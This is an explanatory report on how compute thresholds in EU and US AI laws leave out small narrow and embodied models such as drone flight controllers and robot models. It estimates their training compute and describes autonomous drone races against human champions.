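# Dangerous capabilities in robots, drones and narrow AI models below compute thresholds

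## What do compute-based rules cover, and what do they leave out?

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers whose models exceed it have extra legal duties, such as testing the model for dangers or reporting serious incidents to a public authority. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have compute thresholds in their laws on advanced AI. Legislators had in mind large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which have tended to become more capable with more training compute.

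Much other AI is smaller. The software that keeps a drone locked on a moving vehicle, or guides a robot arm around a worker, may do only that one job and need little computation to learn it. A law with a compute threshold can therefore require scrutiny of a chatbot but miss a drone's targeting model that took less computation to train. A regulator cannot tell from the size of a training run alone what the finished model does, including whether it controls heavy machinery.

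A rule's trigger is the measurable fact that brings a system under the rule, such as the compute used to train a model or the revenue of a company. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many distinct tasks. A narrow model is trained for one task or a small family of tasks. An embodied model is one whose outputs move a physical machine. Some models are both narrow and embodied, but a chess program is narrow without moving a machine, and a household robot's model may handle too many different chores to count as narrow.

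Regulators measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a processor for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly ten years to reach 10^23 FLOP, a thousand years to reach 10^25 and ten thousand to reach 10^26, so developers run thousands of chips at once. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. They acknowledge that their assumption about rental prices is optimistic, and their estimates exclude staff and earlier experiments.

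### The thresholds and what they trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026). These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A general-purpose model that has them is classed as having systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of serious harm to public health, safety or society that can spread widely as other companies build on the model.

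Under that classification, the provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market) must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission enforces them from 2 August 2026, with fines if necessary, according to its *General FAQ*.

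The European Commission's text of *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the compute threshold or after it becomes known that it will. Companies budget their computation before a large run starts, so the duty to notify can apply during training. A provider may contest the presumption with evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), safeguards are not grounds for avoiding the classification, because a model with safeguards still has the risks they are meant to manage.

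The three American states set their compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and add a revenue threshold. California's SB 53 is already in force. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a "foundation model" above the compute threshold, but most of its obligations fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. According to the law firm ZwillGen's summary of the statute, these large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and protect whistleblowers.

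New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York originally used compute to define a large developer as well. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a 2026 amendment replaced that definition with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois copied much from the other two states but also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. The California and New York laws have no such requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

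Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models above the threshold of 10^26 operations today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The 10^26 figure appeared earlier in US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, which required companies to tell the government when they were developing, or planning to develop, a model above that threshold. They also had to report how they secured the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model. The order set a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. President Trump has since revoked the order.

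California's legislature considered a broader version of SB 53. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's drafters narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". They excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed a power that would have let the Attorney General make adjustments by regulation.

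The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statute's final text, which defines an "artificial intelligence model" as any engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". A drone's autopilot easily fits that definition. But the statute defines a "catastrophic risk" as one in which a frontier model, meaning a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. The same deaths would fall outside this definition if a small model contributed to them instead.

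The duties also don't pass down to whoever builds the machine. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A robot maker that rents a language model over the internet would therefore not count as a frontier developer. Similarly, in the European Commission's reading of the EU AI Act, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model (trains it further for its own purpose) becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most robotics and drone companies that start from an existing model would have no reason to use that much.

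### The generality test

These thresholds apply only to models that are broad as well as large. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's law defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to a range of tasks. A model for tracking vehicles from the air would probably not meet that definition, however much computation was used to train it.

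The EU has the most detailed test. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Companies cannot easily check their models against this definition, and the Commission did not think it could list every capability that would qualify. Its 2025 guidelines therefore give an indicator, under which the Commission expects a model to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

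The number corresponds to the compute developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable values inside it, on a large amount of data. The Commission chose it after a public consultation, because it had decided that the smaller models among its earlier reference examples were academic and non-profit research projects that did not represent what the law should cover. It singled out language because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in the Commission's view "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities".

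The guidelines then describe hypothetical models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the indicator's compute threshold, and exclude them for being narrow. A model that only transcribes speech meets both parts of the indicator, since it produces text, but the Commission excludes it because transcription is all it does well. The Commission also excludes models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs for the same reason. Models that play chess or video games, or that simulate weather or physical systems, do not meet the indicator because they generate neither language nor pictures from text.

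None of those examples is a robot or a drone, but the same reasoning applies to both. A model that converts camera images into motor commands generates no language or pictures. Even a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, uses language only as an input, and the indicator concerns outputs. A robot model is harder to classify if its underlying network can still hold a conversation. It might meet the indicator because it can produce text, even if customers use it only for physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

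Conversely, a model that does not meet the indicator still counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it shows significant generality and can do a wide range of distinct tasks. A sufficiently versatile robot model might qualify this way, though the guidelines do not specify how many physical tasks would make a "wide range". The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

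### Designation below the line

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission may designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk even if its training compute does not exceed 10^25 FLOP. It can do so if it finds that the model matches the most advanced models in capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider then has the same duties as if the model had exceeded the threshold, and must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment.

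Annex XIII of the Act, in the version from before the 2026 amendments on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the factors the Commission has to take into account. These include training compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the data set. The Commission also has to consider the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as a named example, and the results of capability tests, such as the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. Other factors are the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model.

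Several of these criteria would fit a robot or drone quite well. The European Commission has written that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating the models underlying AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). But Articles 51 and 52 allow the Commission to designate only general-purpose models, so it cannot designate a narrow model, however autonomous the model is and however many machines run it. A versatile robot model could qualify in principle, but the Commission would have to find it equivalent in capability or impact to the most advanced general-purpose models, and skill at moving objects does not fit that comparison well.

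The Act also lets the Commission amend the thresholds as algorithms and hardware improve. *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's text, describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", to be supplemented with benchmarks. So far, the pressure to change the threshold concerns large models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 2023 figure, with tens of models about to exceed it. The Commission had not committed to doing so, and the July 2026 text still sets the threshold at 10^25.

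### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler explain legislators' reasons for choosing such a blunt measure more fully than the laws do. The main argument they give rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute have lower loss, meaning they predict data better. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. People also rely more heavily on capable models, so a failure can do more harm.

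The other arguments for using training compute are practical. A developer can calculate it easily from the model's specifications and estimate it before training begins, so a regulator can ask for precautions such as protection against theft while the model is being developed. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or code. Developers can often deliberately lower a benchmark score, but compute is difficult to game because cutting it while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small firms.

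Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They therefore argue that a compute threshold should trigger only light, provisional duties, such as notification and testing, and that the test results should determine which more burdensome safeguards follow. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the online platforms that must assess their systemic risks. Some of those platforms may turn out to be harmless, but regulators can use the threshold to decide which ones to examine first.

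This argument concerns general-purpose models. The scaling laws behind it compare models of broadly the same kind as they grow. They offer no way to compare a language model with a flight controller, and Heim and Koessler do not use them for that. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that "certain low-compute models could present significant risks" and leave those partly to other regulation, adding that most requirements in a complete set of AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Compute thresholds were never meant to catch narrow models, so missing them does not refute the case for thresholds. Covering those models therefore depends heavily on other regulation. In the EU, much of that regulation is the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), those rules start only in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside regulated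 products.

Even the method of counting compute is based on language models. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first large training run, and ignore later fine-tuning, partly because fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent and at most about 14 per cent in the cases they know of. They report one exception, a small robotics model called Swift, whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. EU law counts both stages, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that California's law does too. Swift is too small for the choice to make a legal difference, but it suggests that ways of measuring compute developed for one kind of AI do not always suit another.

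### Two ways to fall outside

A model can fall outside a compute threshold because it was trained with too little compute or because it is not general enough, and each gap needs a different fix. If the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^20 FLOP and changed nothing else, many small language models would come under the rules, but a drone's targeting model would not, because the threshold applies only to general-purpose models. If the EU instead kept the threshold at 10^25 and dropped the generality requirement, the rules could cover a very large weather model, but the targeting model would still be excluded because it was trained with too little compute.

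A versatile robot model may already be general enough and lack only the compute, so a lower threshold could cover it, and so in theory could a designation. To cover a small single-task model using training compute, a legislature would have to both lower the threshold and drop the generality requirement. It would then have to decide what to do about all the other small single-task models those changes would cover, from spam filters to chess programs.

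## How much computation does a narrow or embodied model need?

Many developers of small models do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from other details. The estimates are rough, but some narrow models use millions of times less compute than the EU's legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so even a hundredfold error would still leave them below it.

### Estimating training compute

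Training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × training tokens operations, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. For each parameter, the model does one multiplication and one addition to process a token, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and the formula then counts only that fraction. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese laboratory, reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model of the same name has 552 billion parameters, uses 16 billion of them per token when generating text, and trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. Its main training run therefore took about 6 × 16 billion × 45 trillion, or 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

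Training an image detector, which finds and labels objects in pictures, takes about 3 × operations per image × images × passes through the collection. The factor of 3 is there because adjusting the model takes about twice as much work as processing the image. A generic detector that needs 9 billion operations per image and trains for 500 passes over 118,000 images would use about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly six million times less than 10^25. An Nvidia A100 running at its rated speed would finish in under an hour and a half, though real training is slower. If the 9 billion figure counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, as some developers do, the total doubles.

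If a developer reports the hardware and the training time, multiplying the chip's peak rate by the time gives an upper bound on training compute. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a model to race a simulated drone through twelve gates, to serve as the expert pilot in a system that coaches human beginners (*AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Training took about eight hours on one Nvidia RTX 5080, a consumer graphics card. The card can perform about 56 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so eight hours gives at most 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, which happens to match the figure for the detector.

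The true figure is much lower, partly because the same card also simulated the drone's physics. The network that flies the drone has only about 19,000 parameters, and a second network, used only during training, has about 190,000. Wang and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated drones at once for up to 10,000 rounds of 24 steps, and trained on each round's data five times. With those settings, the two networks would require about 6.5 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly 1/250 of the upper bound.

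### Robots that handle objects

Models that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions need far more compute. In a survey that ended in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that had been tested on handling objects in the real world. The table shows five of them, with xAI's language model Grok 4 for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^25 |
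|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 160 times below |
| Helix | Figure AI | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10^22 | 110 times below |
| OpenVLA | Stanford and others | June 2024 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 90 times below |
| GR00T-N1.5 | Nvidia | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 17 times below |
| PaLM-SayCan | Google | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4 times below |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 50 times above |

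Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the training compute of the leading robot models and another to that of the largest AI models of any kind. On those trends, the largest robot models in August 2025 typically used about 1 per cent of the compute of frontier models. Epoch AI left out most of the robotics work it considered, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, because it could not estimate the compute to within a factor of about 30. It found no convincing evidence of larger training runs.

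Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train much larger language models, so Epoch AI doubts that a lack of chips keeps robot models small. It points instead to hardware constraints and a shortage of robot data. Language models can learn from text that people have already written, but much robot data comes from people steering robots by hand, which yields less than 24 hours of recordings per robot per day.

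### Why control can need so little

The racing model takes in 17 numbers, which describe the drone's position and motion and the location of the next gate. It outputs four numbers, which set the total thrust and how fast to turn about each of three axes. This task requires no language or general knowledge. It is also easier than flying a real drone, because the simulator supplies the drone's exact position. A real drone would have to work that out from its sensors, perhaps with a second model. If that model were about the size of the generic detector, the total would still be only a few times 10^18 FLOP.

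Practice in simulation is also fast, and crashes don't damage a real drone. The training settings allow for almost a billion steps, and the drone takes 50 steps per second of flight, so about seven and a half months of flying can be simulated in eight hours.

Speed and weight also limit the size of a model. The racing model makes 50 decisions per second, so it has 20 milliseconds for each one. An onboard model, which runs on a computer the machine carries, has to work this fast on a processor and battery light enough for the machine to lift. Google DeepMind (2026) built its Gemini Robotics On-Device model on Gemma models designed for local devices.

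Very large models are far too slow for this kind of control. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the Galbot Team, from a Chinese robotics company, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller. Guiding a simulated robot's body movements for 30 seconds took 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total, and the simulation had to pause for every answer. None of five attempts at the obstacle course reached the goal.

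GPT-6 Astra did much better when it had more time. In simulated tabletop tasks, mostly picking up objects and putting them in the right place, it succeeded in 49 of 50 trials without help from a specialised robot model. The much smaller π0.5, which had no training on those tasks, succeeded in 18. Small models therefore seem to be enough for fast, well-defined control, while deciding what to do in an unfamiliar scene benefits from much more compute.

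### Does the backbone count?

Most of the robot models in the table build on a backbone, a network already trained on text and images. Epoch AI counts the backbone's full training history if the backbone's parameters affect what the robot does, reasoning that a better backbone can improve the robot's perception and planning. Its compute figure for Google DeepMind's RT-2, for example, includes the training of RT-2's vision-language model and of two older models used to build it.

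The compute figures are smaller when they exclude the training of the backbones. Epoch AI looked at robot-specific training for ten of its 26 models, and the largest amount was about 10^23 FLOP for GR00T-N1.5, around a sixth of that model's total. In the extreme case, PaLM-SayCan, nearly all of the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP went into training a large language model, which the developers left unchanged and used to choose among the robot's skills.

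Counting the backbone's training compute makes sense for predicting what a robot can do, but it rarely changes a robot maker's legal duties. Under the EU's one-third rule for adapted models, a company building on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would have to add about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training to count as a provider. That is more than ten times the compute used in the largest robot-specific training that Epoch AI found.

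Even Epoch AI's totals exclude the upstream compute used for simulation and for generating training data. Nvidia used its Cosmos models, which generate video of physical scenes, to make training data for GR00T-N1, the predecessor of GR00T-N1.5. The largest Cosmos model took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly 20 times as much as GR00T-N1.

In a post written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI describes a similar problem with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Compute policies typically count only the small model's own training. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. A developer could use the same technique to make an onboard robot model more capable than one would expect from its training compute.

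### Will the gap last?

The trend line for robot models in Epoch AI's data grows about 4.5-fold a year. It stood at 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, so at that rate it would have reached 10^25 around July 2026. That date is very uncertain, because the upper edge of the 90 per cent confidence band had passed 10^25 by July 2025 and the lower edge would not reach it before late 2027.

The trend describes recent years poorly, because most of the growth happened between 2018 and 2022. No later robot model in the data exceeds the 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of PaLM-SayCan, and GR00T-N1.5 in 2025 used about as much compute as RT-2 did in 2023. Training compute has also grown slightly faster for frontier models than for robot models, at about fivefold a year, so the fitted lines are not converging.

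ScaleVLA, a vision-language-action model from November 2026, appears to have come closer to the 10^25 FLOP threshold than any other dedicated robot model. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as its backbone, left the backbone unchanged and trained only the added part that produces movements. By Epoch AI's counting rule, the total is at least 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under half the threshold. DeepSeek trained the backbone further after the main run, but the total would reach 10^25 only if that further training used more compute than the main run. The figure is arguably lower, because ScaleVLA runs only the first half of the backbone's layers.

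General-purpose models that can control robots have very probably crossed the threshold already. Grok 4 was at about 50 times the threshold in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model from the following year, is probably above it too. But GPT-6 Astra's compute went into general training, and the law would treat it as a large general-purpose model whether or not anyone connected it to a robot. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a less clear case. According to Google DeepMind (2026), it is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and specialises in reasoning about physical space, but it outputs text rather than motor commands.

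### What more compute buys

Whether robot developers will pay for larger models depends on how much better their robots become. Yu and colleagues compared backbones ranging from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters, using the same robot data and design for the part that produces movements. In simulated tasks with altered objects or surroundings, the largest backbone succeeded 45 per cent of the time, against 31 per cent for the best smaller one. On one set of tasks, the largest also did slightly better with 10 demonstrations per task than a 2-billion-parameter backbone did with 50.

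Size may not be the whole explanation. On tasks with altered objects or surroundings, one 32-billion-parameter backbone did worse than the 2-billion-parameter version from the same family. The DeepSeek backbone has a different architecture from the others and received more than twice as many tokens per observation.

Yu and colleagues then tested each model ten times on plugging in a phone charger with a real two-armed robot. ScaleVLA succeeded nine times and the model with a 2-billion-parameter backbone four times. A version built on π0.5, which was already trained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded eight times. The sample is small, but robot data seems to have made up for most of the difference in backbone size. By the estimates above, the π0.5 version used about 70 times less training compute than ScaleVLA.

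*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024), a broader survey of 327 papers, also found that robots improve slowly as compute increases. Sartor and Thompson fitted curves to experiments that varied data, model size or compute. Error rates fell as a power of each resource. The median exponent for compute was −0.105, so halving the error rate takes 2^(1/0.105), or about 736, times as much compute. By the same calculation, halving it takes about 24 times as much data or 56 times as many parameters.

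The compute figure is uncertain because only one of the 327 papers varied compute, and its training runs used no more than about 10^19 FLOP. The figure is also very sensitive to the exponent: with the mean of −0.141 instead of the median, halving the error requires multiplying compute by about 140.

More recent work also found that data matters more than model size. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), Xiaomi Robotics trained models with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 hours of recordings, made with handheld grippers rather than robots. Larger models predicted movements more accurately, but the amount of data made a bigger difference. A model trained on a quarter of the recordings or less started to memorise its examples and got worse at new ones. Xiaomi Robotics concluded that data was probably the main bottleneck, and trained its full model on more than 100,000 hours. *A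 Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) also reports favourable scaling, using about 20,000 hours of data from nine types of robot.

If data is the main constraint, robot-specific training is unlikely to reach 10^25 FLOP soon. A versatile robot model is more likely to cross that threshold by adopting a larger backbone. A backbone trained with a little over twice the compute of ScaleVLA's would be enough. ScaleVLA already needs four Nvidia H200 data-centre processors, which a warehouse robot could use over a network but a small drone could not carry. Developers of drone detectors and flight controllers have much less reason to use more compute, and their models could use 100,000 times as much training compute and still be below 10^25 FLOP.

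## What can small specialised control models do?

Small models that have been prepared for a course can fly a racing drone around it about as well as the best human pilots. Racing is a good test of this because people and software can be timed on the same track. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that human pilots wear goggles showing the view from a camera on the drone's nose, and steer through a series of gates at 60 to 100 miles per hour.

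In the first series of autonomous drone races, the top speed rose from 0.6 metres per second in 2016, slower than walking pace, to 2.5 in 2019, according to Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*. A drone from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands reached 9.2 metres per second at a larger contest that year, but human pilots were still faster on comparable tracks.

In 2022, Swift, built at the University of Zurich, became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots. It won multiple heats and set the fastest time on the track, and its developers described it in *Nature* the following year. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) calculates from the published flight recordings that Swift's best lap took 5.11 seconds, against 5.19 for the best human lap. But the Zurich researchers controlled the track and the hardware, and they trained part of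 the system with motion capture, in which cameras around the room measure the drone's exact position.

### The 2025 Abu Dhabi race

A contest in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed those advantages. The organisers designed the drone and the track, provided no external positioning system and did not let the teams measure the track precisely. Each race was two laps of a course with 11 square gates in a hall 100 metres long. The gate openings were 1.5 metres wide. The AI teams' drone weighed just under a kilogram and carried one forward-facing camera, a motion sensor and a small Nvidia computer.

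MonoRace, the system that Bahnam and colleagues built at Delft, won the time trial for AI drones and then a knockout tournament against human pilots, beating three former world champions. TU Delft says this was the first time an AI drone had beaten human pilots in an international racing competition.

MonoRace finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, and neither opponent recorded a time. Neither drone recorded a time in the final, so something other than finishing time must have decided it. The two losing semi-finalists, both human, raced each other, and the faster one took 19.14 seconds. MonoRace was clearly fast, but three heats are too few to show how often it would beat a champion.

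The Delft team's other flights give a better idea of the control network's reliability. The team trained six versions and flew them all on the real track. The version that won the time trial completed five of its seven flights. The most reliable version took about 23 seconds to finish the course and completed 38 of 43 flights. Faster versions generally crashed more often.

### How MonoRace works

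The camera takes 90 pictures a second. For each one, the software predicts where the next gates should appear and keeps only that part of the picture. A neural network then marks which pixels belong to a gate. Conventional software fits straight lines to the gate's edges and finds the corners where they cross. It already has the size and position of every gate, so it can calculate the camera's position from the corners.

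A gate is not always in view, and the calculation is less accurate when the gate is far away. Another program therefore combines these positions with readings from the motion sensor, which measures acceleration 1,000 times a second and rotation 2,000 times a second. This gives a continuously updated estimate of the drone's position, speed and orientation.

The control network uses this estimate to fly the drone. It takes in 24 numbers describing the drone's motion, its propeller speeds and the location of the next two gates, and outputs a command for each of the four motors 500 times a second. Swift's control network set the overall thrust and the rate of turn, as a human pilot does with the sticks, and a conventional controller converted these into motor commands. Removing that step allowed Bahnam and colleagues to fly closer to the drone's physical limits. On the competition track, MonoRace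 reached 28.23 metres per second, or just over 100 km/h.

The control network has three layers of 64 artificial neurons, which works out at 10,180 parameters, about half as many as the simulated racing pilot in the previous section. It runs on the drone's flight controller, a 480 MHz chip of a kind used in many small electronic devices. The gate network needs the more powerful Nvidia computer.

Bahnam and colleagues don't report training compute, but they trained the gate network for 100 passes over about 4,000 pictures, most of them synthetic. If the network needed 9 billion operations per picture, like the generic detector in the previous section, its training took about 10^16 FLOP, a billionth of the EU's threshold of 10^25.

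The control network learned entirely in simulation through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It received points for getting closer to the next gate and lost points for crashing, turning too fast or passing through a gate off-centre. Bahnam and colleagues also varied the simulated drone's properties, such as drag and motor response, often by 40 or 50 per cent in either direction. Training on many slightly different drones makes the network more likely to work on a real drone that differs from the simulation.

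An early version switched the motors between minimum and maximum power so often that they overheated. Its scoring had not discouraged this, so the team had to add a penalty for sudden changes in the commands.

### How it failed

MonoRace's sensors caused several of its crashes. Hard turns and vibration pushed the motion sensor past its limit of 16 g (16 times the acceleration of gravity), and its readings could then be very wrong. This made the position estimate drift, so the control network, though working correctly, steered based on the wrong position. Both crashes of the version that won the time trial happened this way. The team added a check that compares each reading with the prediction of a physical model of the drone, and uses the prediction if the two differ too much. All three flights that version made with the check succeeded.

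The camera's long cables also picked up electrical interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the pictures across ten flights. MonoRace completed the course with half its pictures corrupted. On the worst flight, it travelled more than 25 metres without a valid picture and passed through one gate before hitting the next.

Bahnam and colleagues also flew each network 100 times in simulation. The simulated finishing times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less accurate, because the simulator did not fully model errors in the drone's vision. A safety test based on this simulator would have estimated the drone's speed well but its crash rate poorly.

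MonoRace also could not detect other drones. In a race between four AI drones, it caught up with a slower one, flew into it and finished third.

### Later races and research

MonoRace's victory left open whether software is better than the best human pilots. In January 2026, Minchan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, raced an AI drone built by the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. Kim won the best-of-nine final 5–4 (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). In the deciding heat, the AI drone clipped a gate and could not recover.

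TII's drone set the fastest autonomous lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds, against 12.832 for the Delft team, according to Bernama's *A2RL Drone Championship Pits Human Skill Against AI*. A TII researcher told Dajani that the drone's weakness was recovering from mistakes. Unfamiliar lighting could also affect its camera, and turbulence from a nearby drone could affect its sensors and make it lose control. In a separate race between four AI drones, two clipped gates almost immediately and a third spiralled off course.

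Kim had faced a TII drone before, when Bosello and colleagues compared the two in a small arena with motion capture and in a larger hangar without it. In the arena, using only its onboard sensors, the drone averaged 4.65 seconds a lap and Kim 4.71. In the hangar, Kim was faster, averaging 5.80 seconds to the drone's 6.02. The drone's hangar laps were much more consistent, ranging from 5.92 to 6.13 seconds, while Kim's ranged from 5.05 to 6.89. The drone crashed four times in the hangar. Three of those crashes were collisions with Kim, who kept flying after two of them.

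That drone used machine learning only for vision. Two networks, with 3.2 million and 1.1 million parameters, found the gates and their corners, while conventional software planned the route and controlled the flight. Champion-level racing therefore does not require a learned controller. To adapt the gate detector to the hangar, the team labelled 80 pictures by hand, trained a larger general-purpose vision model on them and used that model to label the rest, which is a form of distillation.

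*SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) replaced more of the conventional software with learning. A separate network still marks the gates in each picture, but a single learned model handles every step from there to the motor commands. The drone flew at up to 21 metres per second with all computation on board. The model can estimate the camera's angle in flight, so it can move to a different drone without retraining. As the battery ran down, it estimated how fast the motors could still turn and adjusted the drone's path. The system has not raced against human champions.

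All these systems aim for a fast time and treat other drones as obstacles, if they account for them at all. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) instead trained two simulated drones by racing them against each other. A drone earned points for passing a gate, twice as many if it was in the lead, and a bonus for finishing a lap first. The drones earned no points for speed, overtaking or blocking, but learned all three. In one race with real drones, the leader swung wide as it approached a gate and forced its rival into the frame.

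The drones also took fewer risks when they had less to gain. In one comparison, a drone reached 9.9 metres per second against an active opponent but only 8.7 after the opponent had crashed. Across all simulated match-ups, drones trained with the competitive method won 91 per cent of their races against drones trained in other ways. Their advantage was greatest on tracks with obstacles. Drones trained alone and rewarded for getting closer to the next gate never completed a run on these tracks, because going around an obstacle meant first moving away from the gate.

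These results are further from practical use than MonoRace's. The real drones weighed 32 grams, relied on motion capture for their own positions and their opponent's, and received their commands by radio. The competitively trained drone also coped badly with one unfamiliar opponent that consistently lost to the other drones. The opponent's erratic flying led to draws in all three of their races, and the competitively trained drone crashed twice while clearly ahead.

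### What racing leaves out

A race course is much simpler than a street. The gates are fixed, brightly marked and all the same shape, and the software has a map of them before take-off. MonoRace's corner detection and position estimate both depend on the gates being rectangular, whereas a human pilot can adapt to a new shape without practice. Verraest and colleagues write that systems like MonoRace and Swift "cannot generalize beyond the highly structured settings they were designed for".

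Teams had less preparation in a 2026 contest run by Anduril, an American defence company. In its Californian semi-final, they flew identical drones through gates whose exact positions they did not know in advance. *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*, a Czech news report by Brejlová, describes one team whose drone flew at full speed and crashed into the first gate. The Czech team's drone looked for one gate at a time and passed through it carefully before looking for the next. The team came ninth out of 15 and qualified for the final.

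In a race, the rules also fix which gate comes next, so the software does not have to choose a target, tell a soldier from a civilian or decide whether to strike. MonoRace's gate network can only mark gates. To follow a vehicle, a drone would need a different vision model and a way to predict the vehicle's movements, which may be evasive.

The control method is less tied to racing. The European Space Agency developed it to land spacecraft, because calculating an optimal path the usual way took too long on a spacecraft's computer. A neural network could imitate the results with a small fraction of the processing. The agency could not easily test such networks in space, so it worked with the Delft laboratory to test them on drones. Bahnam and colleagues think the approach could bring near-optimal control to even the smallest and cheapest robots. TU Delft suggests uses such as delivering defibrillators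 and searching for people after natural disasters.

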